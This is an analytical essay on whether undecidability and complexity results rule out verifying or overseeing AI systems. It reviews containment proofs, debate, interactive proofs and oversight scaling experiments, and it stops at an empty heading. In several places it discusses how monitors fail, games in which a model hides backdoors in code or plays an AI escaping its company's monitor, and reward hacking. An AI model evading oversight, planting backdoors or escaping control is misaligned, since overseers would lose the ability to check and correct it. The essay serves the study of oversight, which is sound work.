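If someone wrote a checker that could always tell whether a program finishes or runs forever, anyone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would loop forever if the verdict was "finishes" and stop if it was "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so no checker can always be right. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether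 each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up his own book and does the reverse.

Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that prints "hello".

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, it is undecidable whether a program ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. The Alignment Forum's explainer *Rice's Theorem* gives the corollary that no fully general procedure can check whether code is free of bugs.

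The proof shows that a checker for any such question could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints X, we could use it to find out whether a program M halts. We would write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when M halts, so checking it would reveal whether M halts.

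### A checker for every superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same construction to harm. They imagine a checker that takes a program and data about the state of the world, and decides whether running the program would harm people. Their test case, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary program T and then a routine that harms people. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts. A checker that was always right about harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

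They extend the result from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. It follows that no single algorithm can contain every such machine, meaning stop it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. They conclude that the best we can hope for in practice is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

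The title of the Max Planck Society's press release on the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further than the proof. The proof rules out a checker that stops every harmful program and no harmless one, because containment, as the paper defines it, includes letting harmless programs run. A rule that blocks every program would prevent all harm and be very easy to write. A less drastic rule would refuse any program whose code contains the harmful routine. It would always reject HaltHarm, and it would be wrong only when T never halts. The rejected program would then have run forever without reaching its last line, so the mistake would probably do no damage. Real harm doesn't come as a labelled routine, but the proof assumes that someone has already solved the problem of defining harm.

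*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to understand only the particular program they are working on, not every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and engineers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER accepts that a machine running arbitrary programs would be subject to the halting problem, but points out that designers can build an AI that doesn't run them. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, and this doesn't make them unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

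### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Alfonseca and colleagues compare checkers with a perfect standard, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, compare an AI system with people. They prove that the system can't have three desirable properties at once. The system may answer a question or abstain by outputting "don't know". They define the properties as follows.

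- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it answers at random on some questions, every answer it might give has to be right.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can rest on a proof or on tests, and it can be false.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance, however small, of solving every instance that a human can provably solve.

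Their main task is to decide whether a program halts on every input. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the system, A, always finishes and doesn't behave randomly. It uses a program G that runs A on G's own code:

```
program G:
    if A(G) = "always halts":  loop forever
    otherwise:                 return 0
```

1. Suppose A answers that G always halts. Then G loops forever, so the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
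2. If A gives any other answer or abstains, G returns 0 and halts. So if A is accurate, G halts.
3. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can use steps 1 and 2 to prove that G halts. They have solved an instance that A can't solve, so A isn't human-level.

The full proof drops the two simplifying assumptions. If A could run forever, G might never finish if it had to wait for A, so the full version of G doesn't run A. It takes as input a program P and a written record of A working on P. If the record isn't genuine, or doesn't end with the answer that P always halts, G returns 0. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. If A is accurate, it gives that answer only for programs that always halt, so P finishes whenever G runs it, and G always halts.

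Suppose there were a genuine record of A answering that G always halts. Given its own code and that record, G would have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible. So no such record exists, even for a single run of a randomised system, and A has no chance of giving the correct answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through a network, and checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. In the last case, A must always finish and never enter a harmful state itself.

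They also relax accuracy to a form of calibration, in which A may answer "halts" on a fraction p of its runs as long as the program's true chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. They again assume that A always finishes. The new program runs A on its own code many times to estimate whether p is above or below one half, with a 1% chance of error, and then does the opposite of A's more frequent answer. If A answers "halts" 90% of the time, the program halts at most 1% of the time. If A answers "halts" 30% of the time, the program halts at least 99% of the time. At exactly 50%, the estimate rarely settles, so the program halts at most 10% of the time. A is badly calibrated in all three cases. A can avoid this only by never answering "halts", and then the program halts at least 99% of the time.

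The theorem states that A must abstain on every run, but the proof doesn't quite show this. A could answer "does not halt" on 10% of its runs and still be within 0.25 of the true figure, which is at most 1%. The substance of the result still holds, because A can never give the right answer.

A bigger limitation is that Panigrahy and Sharan require calibration for each program separately, which isn't what the term usually means. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance. Under their definition, each program is its own test. An ordinary program contains no randomness, so it either halts or it doesn't, and if it halts, A must answer "halts" on at least 75% of its runs or on none of them. The theorem doesn't cover a system that is calibrated only in the usual sense.

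The other definitions are just as demanding. One wrong answer in a billion makes a system inaccurate, and a system that misses one instance, even a trick one like G, isn't human-level, however many others it solves. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They have since published the paper, with the same definitions, in the proceedings of FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing.

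People fail in the same way when a program is built around their own answers. Suppose a program halts unless Alice declares that it halts. Alice can't correctly declare that it does, but Bob can. Bob need not be cleverer than Alice, because he succeeds only because the program depends on her answer and not his. Likewise, a second AI that assumes A is accurate can solve G as easily as a person can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, but they point out that retraining A to solve G doesn't help for long, because the retrained system has a new G of its own.

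This theorem also has little bearing on oversight. Trust, in the theorem, is an assumption that people make about A, whether or not they have examined it. The conflict also doesn't grow with capability. A useless system that always outputs "don't know" is perfectly accurate, and G defeats it just as surely as it defeats the most capable system.

### Finite machines, changing machines and supervisors

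*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that no AI can be both fully general and verifiably safe. This single-author preprint from a Spanish university combines classical theorems, which are secure, with new arguments that need more care.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. First-order logic describes objects and the relations between them, and a structure is a set of objects with particular relations. This classical theorem is relevant to a natural objection to Rice's theorem, which is that real computers are finite. If a system and its inputs are finite, a checker could in principle go through every case, but Trakhtenbrot's result shows that this doesn't work for all finite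 systems at once.

The proof uses a statement that describes a completed run of a program M, including its starting state, the rule for each step and the final halt. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when M halts, because only a run that ends is finite. The negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that recognised the statements true in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

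Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as hardware configurations and concludes that an algorithm can check safety on any one configuration but not on all of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem supports this only if there is no limit on the configurations' size. With a limit, there are finitely many configurations, and the theorem doesn't rule out checking them all, though that could take far too long.

From these results he derives a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No verifier can be all three. If it has to cover systems of every size, it can't be both sound and complete, however long it runs. Giving up speed therefore helps only for a fixed finite system, where the trilemma also depends on an unproven assumption about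 how much computation checking takes. Overseers would probably prefer to give up completeness, which works in both settings, because a verifier can be both sound and fast if it refuses to certify anything that it can't quickly prove safe.

#### Self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita next considers AI systems that rewrite their own code. He models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether the successor has the same safety status. He uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can answer this for every program if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. On this view, only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have a lasting safety certificate.

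The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that gives no answer except possibly for input 0. No successor is safe, so anyone who knows the current program is safe also knows the next one won't be. The original question is undecidable here only because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe to begin with.

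Undecidability proves a weaker claim, which is that under some rules of self-modification, no checker can decide in every case whether a system's next version will be safe, even when the current version's behavior is known. Suppose a system counts as safe only if it answers a certain request, and its next version, before answering, will run whatever program the current version outputs. The next version will answer only if that program halts, and no checker can decide this for every program. A particular system with a particular update may still be easy to check.

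#### The regress of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the verification problem. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must be able to run any program, which makes it a general AI too. Nobody can then certify that the supervisor will keep working correctly, and adding a third AI to watch the second leaves the same problem with the third. A weaker supervisor can check only part of the system's behaviour, and the system could misbehave in the rest.

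Being able to run any program is a poor test of general intelligence, since an interpreter for any ordinary programming language can do it, given enough memory. The argument about weak supervisors also applies only to supervisors who judge a system by its outputs on a finite list of inputs. A supervisor can read the code instead. If she sees that a program doubles any whole number it receives, she knows that every output will be even without testing any.

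The physicist Max Tegmark uses this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he proposes that people write a formal specification and an AI then writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. People need only a small proof checker. The checker doesn't have to be intelligent or modify itself, so the regress stops there if the checker and the specification are correct. Whether weak checkers can also judge work that comes without formal proofs is a separate question.

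### Building systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can verify an arbitrary AI after it is built, but they propose building AI from components with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, though they would also have to ensure that each one always halts.

A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check each output with a "judge", a function that accepts or rejects it. This takes about a million tests for 20-bit inputs, but about 10^236 for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is too many to run.

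A less demanding option is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it and replace rejected outputs with a harmless default. The system then never emits an output that the judge rejects, although running the judge takes time and the defaults may make the system less accurate. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge.

The halting problem returns when agents run in loops, since an agent that keeps calling a language model until it finishes a job may never finish. One proposed remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another is a penalty that grows with time, but this seems weaker, since an agent that pursues its goal badly could keep running despite the penalty.

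Halting alone doesn't make a program's other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and output 1 if M has finished and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts for every n, but to know whether it ever outputs 1, we would need to know whether M halts. Melo and colleagues' argument works because they also fix the length of the inputs, which leaves only finitely many inputs to check.

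### Breadth against certainty

These proofs don't establish a trade-off between capability and oversight, because they don't show that checking gets harder as systems get better at their tasks. Rice's theorem contains no measure of how good a program is. It applies to simple and capable programs alike, and some of the programs that are hardest to check are very small.

Alfonseca and colleagues give busy beavers as an example. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, out of all machines with the same number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, no one had managed to prove whether about 40 machines halt, even though these machines have only five states and do nothing useful. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.

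A checker that can handle every machine of a given size must become more complex without limit as that size grows. But a particular large program isn't necessarily hard to check. A program with a million lines that each print one word is easier to check than some five-state Turing machines. This undercuts the suggestion by Alfonseca and colleagues that a superintelligence must be harder to check than a busy beaver because it has vastly more states.

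Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, connect the theorems to capability more directly. They argue that "sufficiently expressive" AI systems have undecidable behaviour, and infer that sufficiently powerful models will be unpredictable. But expressiveness is a threshold that even a simple interpreter can cross, and the proof doesn't distinguish highly capable systems above it from useless ones.

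The theorems show a trade-off between the range of programs we allow and how certain we can be when checking them. For example, if a programming language's only loop is "repeat this n times", with n fixed before the loop starts, every program in it halts, so a halting checker can answer "yes" without reading the code.

The language can provide this certainty only by excluding some programs, including an interpreter for itself. Each program in the language can be given a number. If the language could express U(n, x), the output of program n on input x, it could also express D(n) = U(n, n) + 1. D would then have its own number, d, so D(d) = U(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any language in which every program halts and which can add 1 to a result, so this loss is a lawlike constraint that no invention will remove.

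It needn't reduce capability much, though. We can put almost any ordinary program inside a loop that stops it after 10^20 steps, and it will do exactly what it did before on every task it finishes within that limit. At a billion steps a second, reaching the limit would take more than 3,000 years. The designer becomes certain that the program halts and loses only computations too long to be practical. Certainty about other properties may require tighter restrictions that exclude useful programs, but the theorems don't establish how many.

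Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and training produces one particular network. The theorem therefore doesn't make it impossible to train a neural network and then prove it safe, although people sometimes argue that it does. The practical difficulty is that a large network consists of billions of numbers that weren't chosen to make proofs easy. This is a serious obstacle, but it results from current methods and could change if they do.

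### How defenders of the impossibility reply

Even for one particular program, a proof of safety may not exist. Gumbau Mezquita appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. A verifier that relies on one such formal system will therefore fail to certify some safe AI systems. Overseers can respond by approving only AI systems that come with a proof. How much they give up depends on how many useful ones they have to reject.

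Alfonseca and colleagues think that limiting a superintelligence to verifiable programs would sacrifice too much capability. They expect it to use general-purpose programming languages and to take the state of the world as its input. In their view, problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change rule out anything narrower. This prediction about which programs will be useful is the crux of the dispute, and no theorem supports it. A system with a step limit can handle a very wide range of tasks without running every possible program. Their point about the world is stronger, because nobody can prove that an action is harmless without an accurate model of its effects. But that problem comes from our limited knowledge and would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

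Self-modification gives defenders a better argument. A system that freely rewrites itself can become a program its designers don't know how to check. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking each new version takes time, so each version must either wait for the check or act without a certificate. Letting the checker interact with the system doesn't solve the problem in general either. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties* (2022), a report from Utrecht University, proves an analogue of Rice's theorem for autonomous robots and an impossibility theorem for interactive verification.

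Designers can limit a system to changes they know preserve safety, or require a proof with every change. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both options and concedes that his theorem may not apply to the first. He says both sacrifice generality, because the system will have to forgo some good changes whose proofs are too long or don't exist. This trades some freedom to self-modify for certainty, but neither he nor Alfonseca and colleagues estimate how much. The loss could even shrink as AI improves, if greater capability makes this kind of verification easier. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a neural network's knowledge that can be converted into ordinary code grows with its intelligence, and that very capable systems would therefore be good at turning what they know into provably safe programs.

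## Whether a weaker checker can oversee a stronger system

Most of AI systems' work comes without a formal proof, so a person or program has to judge it. If systems keep improving, the checker will often be less capable than the system. Many people expect oversight to fail then, because they think nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own.

### Predicting and checking

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an EA Forum essay that there is a trade-off between how intelligent a system is and how predictable it is. They reason that intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, so if a simple system can easily predict what another system will do, the other system isn't very intelligent.

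Their main argument concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation in advance. They argue that any method for predicting whether a particular AI system will act safely must be simpler than the system, so the system could apply the method to itself and learn the result before deliberating. That would contradict the assumption, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

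A prediction that a system will act safely can be much less detailed than a prediction of what it will decide. Before she hears a case, a judge can't know how she will rule, but she may know that she won't take a bribe. Designers can also limit a system's options. A chess program that can output only legal moves will make a legal move, however long it searches.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output. They consider the objection that people can know AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will move towards winning without knowing its next move. They reply that we often don't know which goal a trained system has learned. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might turn out to value red floors, and start painting the ground once it has access to paint. This is a good reason not to rely on assumptions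 about a system's goals, but it comes from our ignorance of what training produces and doesn't show that more intelligent systems must be less predictable.

Checking differs from predicting because the checker has the work in front of her. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. For such problems, a checker can be much weaker than whoever found the solution.

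Some answers are too hard to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example from Go. If a very strong program recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply, and the two continue until the game ends, the novice can count the score and see which side won. The program is still just as far ahead of the novice in ability, but the finished game gives the novice evidence they can check.

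### Proofs that checking can be expensive

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, argues that proving an AI system safe becomes exponentially harder as the system becomes more capable. In its model, a policy turns inputs into outputs and is perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output. Its main theorem on checking is that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class coNP. In this class, a "no" answer has a short proof, here a single harmful input, but a "yes" answer may not have one. Unless P equals NP, no method can decide every case in polynomial time.

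For any logical formula, the proof builds a policy whose output is harmless exactly when the input makes the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, so a fast safety checker would also be a fast way to check whether a formula is always true. The number of possible inputs grows from 8 for a formula with 3 yes-or-no variables to about 10^30 for one with 100.

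This argument involves capability only through Yao's assumption that more capable systems can represent more complicated functions, which makes the hardest policies harder to check. The theorem is about the worst policy that anybody could build, but a system that could contain a very difficult formula need not contain one, as with the undecidable programs of the previous section.

The theorem also applies only when the safety requirement is near-perfect. Yao extends it to systems that are allowed some errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest nonzero rate possible. For a system with 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is about 1 in 10^30, so any limit below it allows no errors. Yao suggests that high-stakes uses need an error rate of one in a billion, and places this rate inside the region where verification is intractable. But by Yao's own estimate,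 that region shrinks exponentially as systems become more expressive, and one in a billion is far outside it for a system with 100-bit inputs.

Testing can, in principle, deal with an error rate of that size. If three billion random inputs produce no harmful output, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, however complicated the system is. Yao replies that capable systems search for unusual cases, so the inputs they meet in use won't resemble a random sample. Somebody could also build a policy that causes harm only when it receives a secret key, which random tests would almost never find. Both objections are serious, but the first is a prediction about how capable systems will behave and doesn't follow from the coNP theorem.

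Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, asks how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, any two of them expect nearly the same score on an objective, differing by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

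M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 also doubles it. Extra computing power doesn't lower it, because the bound is on messages, not calculations.

The bound includes no measure of capability, so it applies to two equally brilliant reasoners as well as to a person and a superintelligence. The most important assumption is that every agent must agree with every other about every objective. If an overseer only wants to know whether one system will delete her files, there are two agents and one objective, so the bound is small. Nayebi similarly recommends choosing a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

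The number of states, D, could matter more, because 100 yes-or-no facts about the world already give about 10^30 combinations. Nayebi proves that the communication required grows at least in proportion to D for one class of methods, in which each bit of a message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents must first construct shared starting beliefs in a particular way. Another result covers agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. If those beliefs differ by only about e^−D, which is about 2 in 10^22 when D = 50, noticing the difference can take on the order of e^D samples.

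Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want, is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough space of states. The sampling argument supports this for overseers who wait for rare cases to come up by chance. Overseers who already know which rare cases are dangerous can examine them directly, as Nayebi recommends.

In one of the paper's examples, the upper bound on the number of steps two agents with very loose tolerances need to reach agreement is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The bound guarantees that one particular method will finish within that many steps, but it doesn't rule out a much faster method.

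Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that as an AI agent gets more tools, the share of its work that overseers can evaluate falls towards zero. They reason that the things that need evaluating multiply with each combination of tools, while the effort spent on evaluation grows at most linearly with the number of tools.

Ten tools make 45 pairs, 100 tools make 4,950 and 1,000 tools make 499,500. If overseers can run ten checks per tool and each pair needs its own check, they can cover every pair with ten tools, 20% of pairs with 100 tools and 2% with 1,000. But some properties don't need a check for each combination. For example, an agent's owner can find out whether it has spent more than £100 by looking at the bank account, whichever tools the agent used.

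### Questioning a stronger party

A weak checker can sometimes verify a claim by questioning a much stronger party she doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, her friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers would make her almost certain that the colours differ. Being cleverer wouldn't help a lying friend, because he would still be guessing the result of a coin toss.

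In an interactive proof, a checker questions a more powerful prover. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The checker needs only polynomial time and some coin tosses. The general method translates the whole computation into algebra, which requires an exact description of each step. It doesn't work for a computation that depends on human judgement, such as whether a letter is polite, because nobody can write that judgement as a formula.

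Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for training AI systems, uses an opponent instead of algebra to check answers. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each system learns to win. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate whether the judge should go on holiday to Alaska, as Alice suggests, or Bali, as Bob does. Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about either place, because each debater has a reason to mention whatever would most hurt the other's case.

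Irving and colleagues show that a judge limited to polynomial time could correctly decide any question in PSPACE if two AI systems debated it perfectly. If a single system gave an answer with supporting evidence, the same judge could decide only questions in NP. They call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In a small experiment, two competing programs tried to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

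If debate works, it need not make the finished system slower or less capable. Irving and colleagues put no restrictions on how the debating systems are built, and the judge is needed only during training. Afterwards, the system can answer questions directly, so most of the work of oversight would happen during training.

### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the final balance of an account that starts empty and goes through one million transactions. Alice says it is £5,312,400 and Bob says it is £5,312,900. The judge can add and subtract but doesn't have time to go through all the transactions.

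She first asks both for the balance after transaction 500,000. If they give the same figure, their disagreement must begin later, so she ignores the first half. If they give different figures, she ignores the second half. Either way, they agree about the balance at the start of the remaining half and disagree about the balance at its end, so she repeats the process on that half.

| Rounds completed | Most transactions still in dispute |
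|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 977 |
| 15 | 31 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, only transaction 731,204 is left, a deposit of £500. Alice and Bob agree that the balance before it was £3,900,000. Alice claims that the balance after it was still £3,900,000, and Bob claims that it was £3,900,500. The judge does one addition and sees that Bob is right.

Alice can't avoid this by lying cleverly. Her figures are correct at the start and wrong at the end, so they must go wrong somewhere. She can choose where, but the halving will find it. A dispute over a billion transactions would take only 30 rounds, and the judge's last task would be just as easy.

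Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how many bits such a judge has to read. In their version, Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step. For a calculation with s simple logical operations, she needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million operations (2^20), the limit is 23 bits, and doubling the number of operations adds one more.

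They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits in any debate of this kind if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. This is a lawlike constraint on oversight, but a very mild one, because a million times as much input raises the minimum by only about 20 bits.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already weakened the first assumption with a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest opponent who uses far more.

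### Where debate fails

In a debate, the judge must be able to decide the last step of the argument. This is easy when that step concerns a bank deposit, but an argument about whether an advertisement is misleading may come down to a sentence that sensible people read differently. Nayebi notes that debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge.

A judge who is right about most steps of an argument may still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose she would judge 99.99% of the steps in a million-step argument correctly. She would be wrong about the other 100, and a dishonest debater who knows which ones they are needs to put an error in only one of them. The verdict therefore depends on the steps she judges worst, and her average accuracy could give her a false sense of security.

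Debate also fails if the judge has no access to the relevant facts. In an example from Irving and colleagues, nobody reveals the result of a coin toss, so the judge has no way to choose between a debater who says "heads" and one who says "tails". The halving method works only for simulations without randomness.

A harder problem arises when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. For example, a debater may know that a large number isn't prime but be unable to find its factors.

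Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two primes with about 300 digits each. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has a practical way to find them. Alice splits her claim in two: there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and there is none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, and he loses if he disputes the wrong one. It takes about 1,000 halvings to get down to a single number, so Bob will almost certainly lose even though he is right. Alice may not know where the false step is either.

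In this example, the judge could run the fast test herself, but many questions have no such shortcut. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, roughly those in which small errors in judging how likely each step is don't change the conclusion. It isn't clear how many real arguments are stable.

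### Measuring oversight between language models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games against each other to measure how oversight changes with capability. One model, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight, and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. From the results, the team gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Houdini and one as Guard. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

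p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The checker's chance of winning is 50% if its rating equals the Houdini's and about 9% if the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The team measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models.

They studied four games. In Mafia, five villagers talk to each other and vote to find one hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two answers after three rounds of argument. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five turns whether the AI escaped.

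| Game | Effect of a stronger Houdini | Effect of a stronger Guard | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Houdini wins more | Guard wins more, with a larger effect | 13.5% |
| Debate | Little change | Guard wins more | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini wins more | Guard wins slightly more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Little change | Guard wins more | 9.4% |

The team estimated the percentages in the last column from lines it fitted to the ratings. Debate's 51.7% is higher than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The other percentages depend partly on the games' rules. For example, Mafia with two killers could give a quite different result.

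In Debate and Wargames, a given Guard did about as well against strong Houdinis as against weak ones. The Debate result comes from the TruthfulQA question set. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, neither side did much better as its ability increased.

Stronger Houdinis won more often in Backdoor Code because they were more likely to produce a working backdoor. The Guards detected working backdoors about equally often whether the Houdini was strong or weak. Mafia is therefore the only one of the four games where stronger models seem to have become better at deceiving the Guards, and even there, extra ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis.

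This evidence is limited. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the team told them to deceive rather than training them to. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. Debaters could also mislead the judge by secretly cooperating, which the experiment didn't test. Earlier debate experiments, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues in 2024, found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate, but they compared only a few models.

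#### Chains of checkers

A large gap can be divided into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and their estimates for a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps.

Their formula shows when a chain helps. Suppose a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, and both ratings rise point for point with general ability. If the Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher than the Guard's, their ratings are equal and the Guard succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is divided into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

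If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step across the 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and a chain of two steps succeeds only 6%. So the chain helps only where the task favours the checker. The calculation also multiplies the steps' success rates as if they were independent, but in a real chain an early mistake could make later ones more likely.

#### Shared mistakes

A checker can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and a checker misses a random 20% of those wrong answers. Then 2% of all answers are wrong and get through. If the checker instead shares half of the system's mistakes, it misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so 6% of all answers are wrong and get through.

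Adding checkers of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Three independent checkers would miss errors in only 0.08% of answers, but three that share the same half of the system's mistakes would miss errors in slightly more than 5%. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues report that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

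The most capable checker isn't always the best. A checker that shares half of the system's mistakes and catches 80% of the others catches 40% in total. A weaker checker that shares none of the system's mistakes and catches 60% of them is more useful. The growing similarity between the mistakes of checkers and systems is probably a tendency rather than a law, since developers could train a checker on different data or build it differently.

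### What depends on the task and what on the gap

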